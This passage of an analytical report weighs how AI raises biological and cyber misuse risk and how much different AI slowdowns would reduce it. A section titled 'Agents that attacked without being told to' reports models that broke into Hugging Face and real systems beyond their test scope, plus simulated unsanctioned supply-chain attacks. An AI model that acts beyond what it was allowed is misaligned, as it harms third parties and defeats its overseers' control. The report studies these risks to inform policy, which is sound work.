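Multiplying each group's size by its ability and willingness, using Righetti's inputs, gives the expected number of attempts by people who could succeed. Without AI, PhD biologists account for about half of these attempts. In the AI scenario they account for about a tenth, and nearly three quarters of the increase in attempts comes from people with a science or engineering degree. So people with such degrees may matter more than either complete beginners or specialists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, similarly suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

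How much of the barrier remains for that middle group depends on how much laboratory experience matters. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity specialists put too much weight on it, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. The Active Site trial is evidence against the strong form of this claim, since about 94% of participants failed to finish even with a laboratory and materials provided. But half the participants came from outside biology, and we can learn little from the trial about someone with two years of lab work who is stuck on one problem. METR's essay calls for researchers to start piloting trials of experts now, and warns that these will be harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.

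The emphasis on less specialised people seems right when the concern is the number of large epidemics, because there are so many such people. It is less convincing for extinction, because someone who uses AI to copy a known pathogen can cause a terrible epidemic, but probably not one that kills everybody. If AI adds to extinction risk through biology, it seems more likely to do so by helping skilled groups create something new.

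### From a large epidemic to extinction

All the risk figures above concern epidemics, usually those with at least 100,000 deaths. A delay model like Binder's counts only extinction. To use the figures there, an analyst has to multiply them by the chance that such an epidemic would kill everyone:

extinction hazard = epidemic hazard × chance that the epidemic causes extinction

People often skip this step, though it changes the result more than any other part of the calculation. In Righetti's model, an epidemic that takes off kills 2.5 million people in the central case, with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million. Even 10 million deaths would be about one person in 800 worldwide.

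The table starts from an AI-enabled increase of 1.2 percentage points a year, the difference between the experts' two forecasts. It uses the same illustrative delay model as before, with other extinction risks at 0.1% a year. The last column gives the difference between the best wait if delay removes all the misuse and the best wait if it removes none.

| Chance that a large epidemic kills everyone | Extinction hazard from misuse, per year | Difference in the best wait |
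|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.12% | 8 years |
| 1 in 100 | 0.012% | 13 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0012% | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012% | 4 days |

So the same epidemic forecast can make the placement of misuse a major question or an irrelevant one. (If other extinction risks were ten times lower, at 0.01% a year, each row would have roughly the difference now shown one row above it.)

There is no good way to measure the conversion. One approach is to assume that the chance of exceeding a given death toll falls smoothly as the toll rises, in proportion to

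(number of deaths)^(−α)

where a larger α means that very large disasters are rarer. Going from 100,000 deaths to 8 billion is an 80,000-fold increase. If α is 0.5, about 1 in 280 large epidemics would kill everyone, and if α is 1, about 1 in 80,000 would. There are no AI-enabled epidemics from which to estimate α, and the curve may not stay smooth that far out anyway. Remote communities, immunity and quarantine all make it much harder to kill the last 1% of people than the first. Then again, an attacker who wanted extinction might plan for exactly that, which natural diseases don't.

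Forecasts provide another rough conversion. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 0.01% and biorisk experts put it at 1%, or about 0.00013% and 0.013% a year. Dividing these by the baseline epidemic risk of 0.3% a year implies that between 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 23 large epidemics would cause extinction. Neither number is very reliable, because the calculation mixes surveys with different participants and dates. The hundredfold gap between them probably reflects real uncertainty about the risk.

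The share of epidemics that could end humanity may also differ between the risk without AI and the risk AI adds. If AI mostly lets more people make known pathogens, epidemics become more common but that share goes down. AI that helps discover new pathogens could raise it. Righetti estimates that adding this ability to the scenario would increase expected deaths from 14,000 to 50,000 a year, through some combination of more frequent and more severe attacks.

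Bostrom's model doesn't need the conversion, because it can include every death. But Righetti's AI scenario adds only about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or 0.00015% of the world's population, to a model in which 2.5% of people die each year anyway. The possibility of extinction could easily outweigh this. A 0.001% yearly chance of killing everyone amounts to 80,000 expected deaths a year, more than five times the total for lone attackers in Righetti's scenario. Unlikely, extreme outcomes such as extinction therefore matter in both models, and the evidence covers them worst.

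### What range the evidence supports

A reasonable range for the annual risk that AI-enabled misuse causes an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths is about 0.05% to 1%. The low end is consistent with the 0.2% forecast by people who had seen the Active Site results, since that figure also covered accidents and attacks without AI. The high end is close to Righetti's scenario and the experts' conditional forecasts, which either assume practical abilities that no trial has found or rely heavily on test scores. The lower half of the range is more plausible for the models of 2025. It is harder to say which half fits the models of late 2026, because they give better advice than the ones in the trial.

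The two tournament-based conversions give an extinction hazard of about 0.00002% to 0.04% a year, a 2,000-fold range. The lower end probably deserves most of the weight, because the higher conversion comes from only seven biorisk experts. Across this range, whether misuse is counted as AI risk or background risk changes the best wait in the illustrative delay model by between less than a day and a little over three years. The deliberately high hazard of 0.4% a year in the earlier examples is ten times the 0.04% upper figure.

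The range applies to AI models that cannot replace rare experts, but an analysis of delay has to cover years in which later models may be able to. A system past Anthropic's second threshold could raise both the number of attacks and the chance that any one of them is unsurvivable, which would multiply the risk by the product of the two increases. An analyst who uses a constant hazard based on the 2025 trial would miss this, and would do better to raise the hazard from the date they expect such a system to arrive.

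## How far has AI raised the danger from cyberattacks, and does it belong in the same account?

Criminals and spies already use AI to break into computers, whereas no one is known to have started an epidemic with AI's help. Analysts can therefore study real cyberattacks as well as tests of what the models can do.

### What the tests found

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested AI models since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that by late 2025 models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

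The AI Security Institute also estimates the length of task that models can finish, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models exceeded that trend. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, which would take an expert roughly 8 to 12 hours. Those tasks are now too easy to show how capable the best models are.

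For a harder test, the AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks for models to break into. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of them, which was small and weakly defended. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December both Astra models could break into Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did.

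GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the network in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cautions that the institute had turned off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A company with alert staff would be a harder target, but at about $50 a run, an attacker could afford to fail many times.

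OpenAI's ratings are also more severe for hacking than for biology. In September it said Astra had reached its "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" but not "Critical" for biology.

### What attackers have done

Real attacks have lagged behind the tests. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no fully autonomous attack, TechInformed reported. In the most striking case by then, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Chinese spies used its Claude Code tool to automate most of their attacks on about 30 companies and government bodies. Only a small number of those attacks succeeded, according to Briefly's *AI agents can't pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks*.

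Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with victims in several sectors. Attackers were using software designed to help organisations test their own defences, often with cheap open-weight models. One such program was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission. But the NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the tools didn't let attackers do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do.

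So far, AI seems to have made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without much changing their goals. But the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. A delay model requires estimates of how many people such attacks would kill, or how much likelier they would make some larger catastrophe, and neither the tests nor the incident reports provide them.

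### Finding a flaw and fixing it

A program's makers can use a model to find flaws in it as easily as an attacker can. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* makes this point about frontier models in general. Biology has no close equivalent. Learning how to make a pathogen more dangerous doesn't teach someone how to stop it, and even a good vaccine has to pass trials and reach billions of people. In cybersecurity, protection can arrive at almost the same time as the danger, so the harm depends on how long people take to adopt it.

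A simple formula shows why. If organisations fix flaws about as fast as attackers learn of them, then

flaws open to attack = flaws found per month × months to fix each one

Suppose attackers learn of 100 flaws a month and organisations take two months to fix each one. About 200 flaws are then unfixed at any time. If AI raises discovery to 1,000 a month and repair times stay the same, about 2,000 will be unfixed. To keep the number at 200, organisations would have to cut the repair time to about six days.

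Software makers are fixing flaws much faster than before. In Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the head of the NCSC says that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. At the start of November, officials had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

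But a published fix protects nobody until someone installs it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. In 2025 the NCSC had already predicted, according to Tech Monitor, that AI would shorten the brief interval between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack. The autumn's attacks also relied on weaknesses that defenders already knew about. AI has clearly helped the people who write fixes, but it's much less clear that it has helped those who have to install them, such as a hospital with a small IT department and equipment it can't easily switch off.

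Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that a defender's AI agent that crashes a server may take down the hospital it was protecting, while an attacker whose agent does the same can try another server. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026), but many won't manage that.

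### Letting defenders go first

Developers can give defenders more time by controlling who gets a model's strongest capabilities. When OpenAI announced Astra's broad release, it said it would at first limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Those testers can look for flaws before most attackers have an equally good tool.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies told organisations that they had only months to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. The companies also argue, in an open letter quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), that defenders can use this window to fix weaknesses that have built up over years. Several signatories sell the AI in question, so they have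 an interest in this hopeful view, but the record number of fixes gives it some support.

The head start is probably short, since the AI Security Institute found in mid-2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by only four to seven months. That is plenty of time to fix a web browser that updates itself overnight, but it may not be enough to fix a water plant's 20-year-old control system.

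If the backlog of old flaws is finite and defenders work through it, the danger from cyberattacks could peak early and then decline. A long delay would then add less cyber risk than this year's danger multiplied by the number of years. But new software could refill the backlog, especially if people use AI to write far more of it than anyone checks.

### The cryptography findings

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them, shows both how well early discovery can work and how badly.

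In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. HAWK was a candidate for the new "post-quantum" cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. No production system depended on it, so AI exposed the problem before anyone could be harmed. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was choosing new standards anyway.

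On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Three days earlier, the NSA, the US agency responsible for codebreaking and for protecting classified systems, had also said, with two other agencies, that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

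Outsiders can't judge how serious this is. On 3 December, experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They may still be right, because a weakness can greatly reduce the computation an attack needs without making the attack practical. The companies haven't named the affected methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects guesses from well-connected specialists, which mostly point to elliptic-curve cryptography, one of the two main methods that secure web traffic.

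Replacements already exist, but installing them everywhere takes years. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that an executive order signed in June set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for US agencies to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. A few months' head start does little for an organisation on the 2035 schedule. Soghoian also worries that a panicked migration could itself disable important systems.

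Repair also comes too late for some data. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A software update can keep out attackers who haven't yet got in, but new encryption can't protect messages that have already been copied.

The companies point out that the weaknesses were always there, which makes it hard to count all this as harm caused by AI. If every AI company had stopped work in 2025, the same flaws would still be in the internet's underlying systems, perhaps unknown to anyone or known only to a government that was quietly using them. Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew, and no outsider can say. AI progress therefore made people safer if someone hostile would otherwise have found the flaws first, and less safe if nobody would have found them before the migration finished. An analyst estimating what a pause would have changed has to guess which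 of these would have happened.

### A danger that works through other dangers

It is hard to see how a cyberattack could kill everyone directly. A long failure of power and water systems could kill millions, but many people live where they could survive without either. In a model that counts only extinction, the direct hazard is probably close enough to zero to leave out. A model like Bostrom's can count the deaths, but attacks that killed 100,000 people every year would add only about 0.001 percentage points to a death rate of 2.5%.

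That doesn't mean a delay model can ignore cyberattacks. In *The Precipice*, Ord distinguishes existential risks from "risk factors", which make existential catastrophes more likely without necessarily causing one themselves. He measures a factor's contribution by comparing the world as it is with one where the factor is as low as it could be:

contribution = P(catastrophe, as things are) − P(catastrophe, with the factor at its minimum)

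Ord's main example is war between great powers. He guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if people knew no such war would happen. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6, so by his estimate war contributes more than a percentage point, mostly through the weapons and recklessness it would encourage.

Cyberattacks could work in the same way. An attack that disabled hospitals during a pandemic would make the pandemic worse, and a government might mistake an intrusion into its missile-warning systems for the start of a nuclear strike. Thieves could also steal an advanced AI model and launch it with less care than its makers would.

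To include a risk factor, an analyst can multiply the hazards already in the model instead of adding another one. Suppose the world spends a fraction s of its time in a severe cyber crisis, and other extinction hazards are R times their normal level while a crisis lasts. If their normal level is b, the average is

b × [1 + s(R − 1)]

With invented values of 5% for s and 3 for R, the illustrative background rate rises from 0.1% to 0.11% a year. The best wait falls by about 11 months, from 30.1 years to 29.1, even though nobody in the model dies from a cyberattack. If a slowdown would prevent some share, a, of the crises, only the rest should count against the slowdown, so the added term becomes (1 − a)s(R − 1).

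Now suppose that cyber crises raise the launch risk instead of the background risk. A launch during a crisis is three times as risky, perhaps because thieves or a panicked government are in charge, and the chance of a crisis is again 5%. The average launch risk today is then 22% instead of 20%, and the best wait *grows* by about 11 months. The same danger can therefore be a reason to hurry or to wait, depending on which risk it raises. If it raises both by 10%, the two effects nearly cancel.

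This makes cyber risk quite different from biological misuse, which adds its own route to extinction. If better vaccines halved the danger from pandemics, they would also halve whatever cyberattacks add through pandemics. Treating cyber risk as a separate hazard would miss that effect. But applying the multiplier to a forecast of nuclear war can still count hacking twice, because the forecaster has probably allowed for some already.

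The values of s and R are pure guesses, and no survey cited so far can replace them.

### Agents that attacked without being told to

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had meant them to. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

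The AI Security Institute then tried to reproduce the behaviour safely, by giving models a hacking test in which another AI system simulated everything they touched, to see whether they would attack targets outside the test. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The institute had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks, so the result shows what the model attempts but doesn't show whether the filters would stop those attacks in public use.

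These incidents aren't misuse, because the people involved wanted the models to attack only a test target. They aren't loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense either, since OpenAI could presumably switch its models off.

An analyst who sorts risks by type of threat would group the Hugging Face break-in with break-ins by criminal gangs. One who sorts by cause would count it as an AI risk, more clearly than misuse, because no human attacker supplied the motive. One who sorts by timing would count it as background risk.

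Sorting incidents by decision means separating those that a delay would prolong from those it would postpone. Companies can prevent many of these break-ins without a slowdown by sealing off their test environments, so an analyst shouldn't credit a delay with preventing them.

These incidents matter to a delay model more as evidence about later systems than for the damage they caused. If models exceed their instructions more often as they become more capable, the risk of launching a superintelligence may be higher than the analyst thought. Raising the illustrative launch risk from 20% to 25% lengthens the best wait by just over two years. The evidence for such a change is limited, because the models were in tests that told them to hack something, and a model that goes too far in a hacking exercise may behave well elsewhere. An analyst who raises the launch risk for this reason can also count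 the break-ins as background risk without double-counting, because the launch risk covers a future superintelligence and the background risk covers the agents people are using now.

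## Would slowing frontier AI also slow the spread of dangerous help?

The avoidable share, the fraction of the misuse hazard that a slowdown would remove, has so far been an invented number. Its highest value, 1, came from an example in which a government slowed the whole field before intermediate AI existed, and it is probably too late for that. A slowdown that began tomorrow could stop misuse from getting worse, but people would keep the models they already have.

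A rough formula shows how much this limits the avoidable share. Suppose that without a slowdown the misuse hazard would grow to g times today's level by some later year, and that the slowdown would prevent a share s of that growth. In that year,

avoidable share = s × (1 − 1/g)

If the hazard would have tripled, a perfect freeze removes two thirds of it, and a slowdown that stops half of the growth removes one third. If the hazard would have grown by a fifth, even a perfect freeze removes only a sixth. So two people can agree on what fraction of the growth a slowdown would stop and still disagree about the avoidable share, because one expects AI to become much more dangerous and the other doesn't.

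### What would keep spreading

Open-weight models are the main way dangerous help could keep spreading if frontier AI slowed. Most of the capable ones are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, and some are small enough to run on a personal device.

How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the test. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives a lag of six to seven months in hacking as of October 2026. On a broad index of ability, Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six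 months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to the tests they can see.

Leading open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly half a year, and the evidence on whether that gap is closing is mixed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's broad measure of the lag rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four.

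Most of what closed models can do when a slowdown starts will therefore probably reach open models within a year, even if the leading companies do no further work. The hardest abilities may take longer. The AI Security Institute warns that its figure doesn't predict whether open models will match the jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was still far behind the best US models on hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

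When an ability reaches an open model, it usually has weaker safeguards. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model, answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested. The tests measured how willing the models were to answer, not whether the answers were right. Anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own machines can also get around its safeguards.

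Existing models can do real damage without further progress. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. The model is already public, so no slowdown would change this.

The cost of an AI-enabled attack is also likely to fall. Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a $1,000 attack would cost about $110 a year later, though rates measured on general tests may not carry over to hacking. Open models are already cheap. On hacking tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, the AI Security Institute paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and put the cost of DeepSeek V4-Pro at 28 cents.

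There are also more computers to run these models on. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Some slowdowns would make the capacity to run existing models grow faster. If a company that uses half its chips to serve customers had to stop training and used all its chips to serve customers instead, its capacity to serve existing models would double.

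Cheap, plentiful AI matters much more for hacking than for making pathogens. A criminal can attack 10,000 companies and profit if one attack works, so halving the price of AI leads to many more attempts. Making a pathogen takes good advice, which requires at most a few dollars' worth of computing, and then months in a laboratory, so the price of AI hardly matters there, but the quality of its advice does.

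Developers can also improve a model without building a new one. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that its GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the further training that adapts a finished model. Users also get better at working with models, and the novices in the Scale AI and SecureBio study still had a lot to learn about doing so.

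Finally, a delay of frontier AI could miss specialised biology software, which needs far less computing power than a chatbot. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (elementary calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, it set the threshold at 10²³, a thousand times lower. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in about 11 days on 128 processor cores, using less than 10²² operations. University groups can afford that much computing, and they often publish what they build.

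These programs are of little use to beginners, who wouldn't know what to do with the output. But trained biologists can use them best, and they are also the group that matters most for extinction risk. Slowing frontier AI would affect the use of these programs only indirectly, by delaying general-purpose models that make them easier to use.

### What a slowdown would hold back

Frontier companies reach each new level of ability first, so slowing them postpones the next level. The most important example is a model past Anthropic's second biological threshold, which could replace rare experts. Nobody has published such a model, so a slowdown can still, in principle, postpone this danger entirely.

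Slowing frontier AI can also limit what other developers copy. They can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers (distillation), or steal the stronger model or its methods. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that slowing US companies would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal.

How much a pause by the leading developers would slow the spread of dangerous help depends on whether the developers behind them are copying or working independently. Suppose the leaders stop for a year and open models trail them by six months. Developers who can only copy will reach the leaders' level after six months and then get stuck. By the end of the year, their models will be six months behind where they would have been without the pause, and six months later they will be a full year behind. The pause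 will not slow developers who don't need the leaders.

Real followers are somewhere in between. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse than US models on the hardest hacking tasks, which would make sense if copying transfers common skills better than rare ones. This suggests that followers depend on frontier models. But Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and are held back by limited computing power. If that's right, they could slowly overtake a paused frontier as they got more chips. Z.ai's success with post-training is consistent with both explanations, because a company can do post-training on its own data or on another model's answers.

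A slowdown would also reduce AI's general effect on science. If the strongest models are what speed up biology, holding them back delays both some dangerous discoveries and some vaccines.

### Four kinds of slowdown

A pause by the leading laboratories alone may be the hardest kind of slowdown to sustain. Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if all the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, as Scientific American reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa tells the magazine there is "zero chance" of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes a milder approach, in which companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He says that this doesn't mean halting training and that even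 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

He is mainly thinking of alignment there. For misuse, open models would take the first half of a one-year pause to catch up with what closed models could already do. After that, the pause would hold back companies that depend on copying. Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories don't use much of the world's AI computing power, so outsiders would have the means to continue. The share of misuse that a pause could avoid looks low if the pause lasts a few months and moderate at best if it lasts longer.

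Delaying the release of finished models works differently, because the company can keep training and using its models internally. The US has a version of this, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, which reportedly doesn't cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration hasn't published the framework, so outsiders can't tell exactly which models it covers.

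While a company holds a model back, outsiders can't misuse or distil it unless they steal it. If the misuse hazard triples every two years and every developer released each model three months late, the hazard at any moment would be about 13% lower. If open-weight developers kept to their old schedule, the reduction would be closer to zero. Delay would therefore avoid only a small share of the misuse hazard. But holding a model back needn't postpone superintelligence or the protection it might bring, so it needn't add years of exposure to other dangers.

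The AI Futures Project's most detailed policy work is on limiting training in one country. Its simplest option for the US is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce this by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. A looser option would require them to use at least 70% for customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

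A law slowing frontier AI would bind every US frontier company, so no American rival could undermine it by continuing, and foreign companies would have less to copy. It wouldn't stop Chinese companies from releasing open weights, and the AI Futures Project concedes that even under a full pause, people would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. The share of AI-enabled misuse that the law could prevent would start low and could become moderate after about a year.

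Another of the group's options could help with loss of control while doing little about misuse. Companies could use a model for their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still sell their newest models, so the public would get each one before the company's researchers did. The delay would give society more time to adapt and make it harder for a misaligned model to sabotage the next one. But it would keep a given model from a terrorist for longer only to the extent that it slowed AI progress overall.

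The broadest proposals cover every country. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for a "Compute Pause Button", a system for preventing training runs above a critical size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would also restrict research into better algorithms. It would ban post-training existing models with more than 10²³ operations, which might prevent some gains like those Z.ai made with GLM-5.3.

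According to the draft treaty's commentary, governments can't feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public, only from making large modifications to them, so small modifications would remain possible. By the treaty's figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring begins. The post-training limit is ten times higher, or about ten weeks on the same chips. Removing a model's refusals takes much less computation than that. Training a program like AlphaFold 2 would also fall below the monitoring level.

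Even so, this is the only one of the four slowdowns that would stop new open-weight models from getting much more dangerous, so it has the highest avoidable share. The table applies the formula from the start of the section to a hazard that would otherwise triple in two years. It assumes each slowdown lasts the full two years, except for delayed releases, where every model comes out three months late throughout. The shares of growth prevented are guesses based on the evidence above, assuming people comply.

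| Slowdown | Share of the growth prevented | Avoidable share after two years | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause by leading laboratories alone | 10–50% | 7–33% | Low to middling |
| Release of finished models delayed by three months | 0–20% | 0–13% | Low |
| Training limit in the US | 30–60% | 20–40% | Middling |
| Worldwide halt that covers open weights | 70–90% | 47–60% | High |

If the hazard would have grown tenfold instead of threefold, the worldwide halt could avoid 63–81% of it. In the first six months, though, even a perfect freeze could remove only about a quarter of a hazard that triples every two years, because the hazard would have had little time to grow.

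### The ceiling and the head start

Supporters of a slowdown argue that open models have followed closed ones, so slowing frontier development would also limit the capabilities that can spread later. Opponents say the dangerous models have already been released, so a slowdown would leave nearly all near-term misuse untouched and deprive defenders of better tools.

Opponents of a pause have the stronger case on hacking over the next year. Pausing frontier AI wouldn't change the cheap open-weight models that attackers are using or the weaknesses they exploit, which defenders already know about.

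Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the same AI systems that pose risks are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI, and this is true of existing systems as well as future ones. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. A critic in the same article thinks people overstate the value of open models for defence, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. But a hospital that is slow to adapt lacks time and staff more than it lacks a better model, and a slowdown might give it some of that time.

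The effect depends on who slows down. Defenders now get a head start because closed models lead open ones by about half a year. If only the leading laboratories pause, open models catch up and the head start disappears just as attackers' tools become more capable than ever. A worldwide halt would preserve the lead. Delaying release could lengthen it if developers let trusted defenders use the model during the delay. A delayed release may therefore do more for cybersecurity than the low avoidable share suggests, while a pause by the leading laboratories alone may do less.

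The argument that a slowdown delays the most capable help is stronger for biology, and strongest for extinction. Most of the extinction hazard probably comes from new pathogens, and a slowdown can still postpone the models that would help skilled people create them. The share of the hazard that a delay can avoid should therefore be higher in a delay model that counts only extinction than in one that counts every death. The main reason to doubt this is that specialised biology software may give skilled people some of the same help without a frontier model.

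Using a single avoidable share for all misuse would miss these differences. For a long US training limit, roughly 10% for hacking and 40% for extinction through biology would be more sensible than 25% for everything, though the evidence isn't enough to determine either number precisely.

### Cutting misuse without delaying AI

Governments can also act against misuse directly. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check whether an order matches a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to order it. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily. Screening works no matter where the customer got advice, so it covers people who used open-weight models, specialised software or no AI at all. However, it is only as effective as the checks of the least careful supplier, and it does little to stop a government that has its own equipment.

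Rules on release apply to the models themselves. Amodei argues that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on what safeguards its developers install and how they test them. That fairly describes closed models, but for open ones the decision that matters is whether to publish them at all. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) points out that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A US rule against publishing the most dangerous models would also have limited reach when most of the capable open models come from China.

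Hedlin wants the US to make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that it doesn't leave the field to China. That could reduce accidents and casual misuse, because most users will keep the safeguards that come with a good model. It would do much less to stop determined attackers, who can remove the safeguards or choose a Chinese model.

In a delay model, these measures have a large advantage over a slowdown because they reduce the misuse hazard without adding years of exposure to asteroids and natural pandemics. They may also reduce misuse more. The biosecurity experts expected closed, well-guarded models and mandatory screening to reduce the yearly epidemic risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. That cut of about two thirds is larger than the one the table gives for a worldwide halt, though it depends on the best models staying closed.

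Targeted measures would also make it less important to get the avoidable share right. In the illustrative delay model, the avoidable share can change the best wait by at most a little over three years. If screening and safeguards cut the upper estimate of the extinction hazard from biological misuse by the same two thirds, that maximum would fall to just over one year.

That calculation probably overstates the value of screening. Skilled groups with money, and perhaps a government behind them, are the most likely to create something capable of killing everyone, and they can most easily do without a commercial DNA supplier. Screening should prevent a good share of ordinary attacks by individuals. Withholding a model that could do the work of experts may be more useful than screening against a well-equipped group, but only a slowdown or a decision not to release the model would keep it from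 them.

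## Does slower progress through the dangerous stage raise or lower the total risk?

Slower progress makes the dangerous stage, when intermediate AI is the best available, start later and last longer. It delays expert-level models, but once they exist, it also delays protection from them. Whether the total risk rises or falls depends mostly on what else improves in the meantime.

### The argument for going faster

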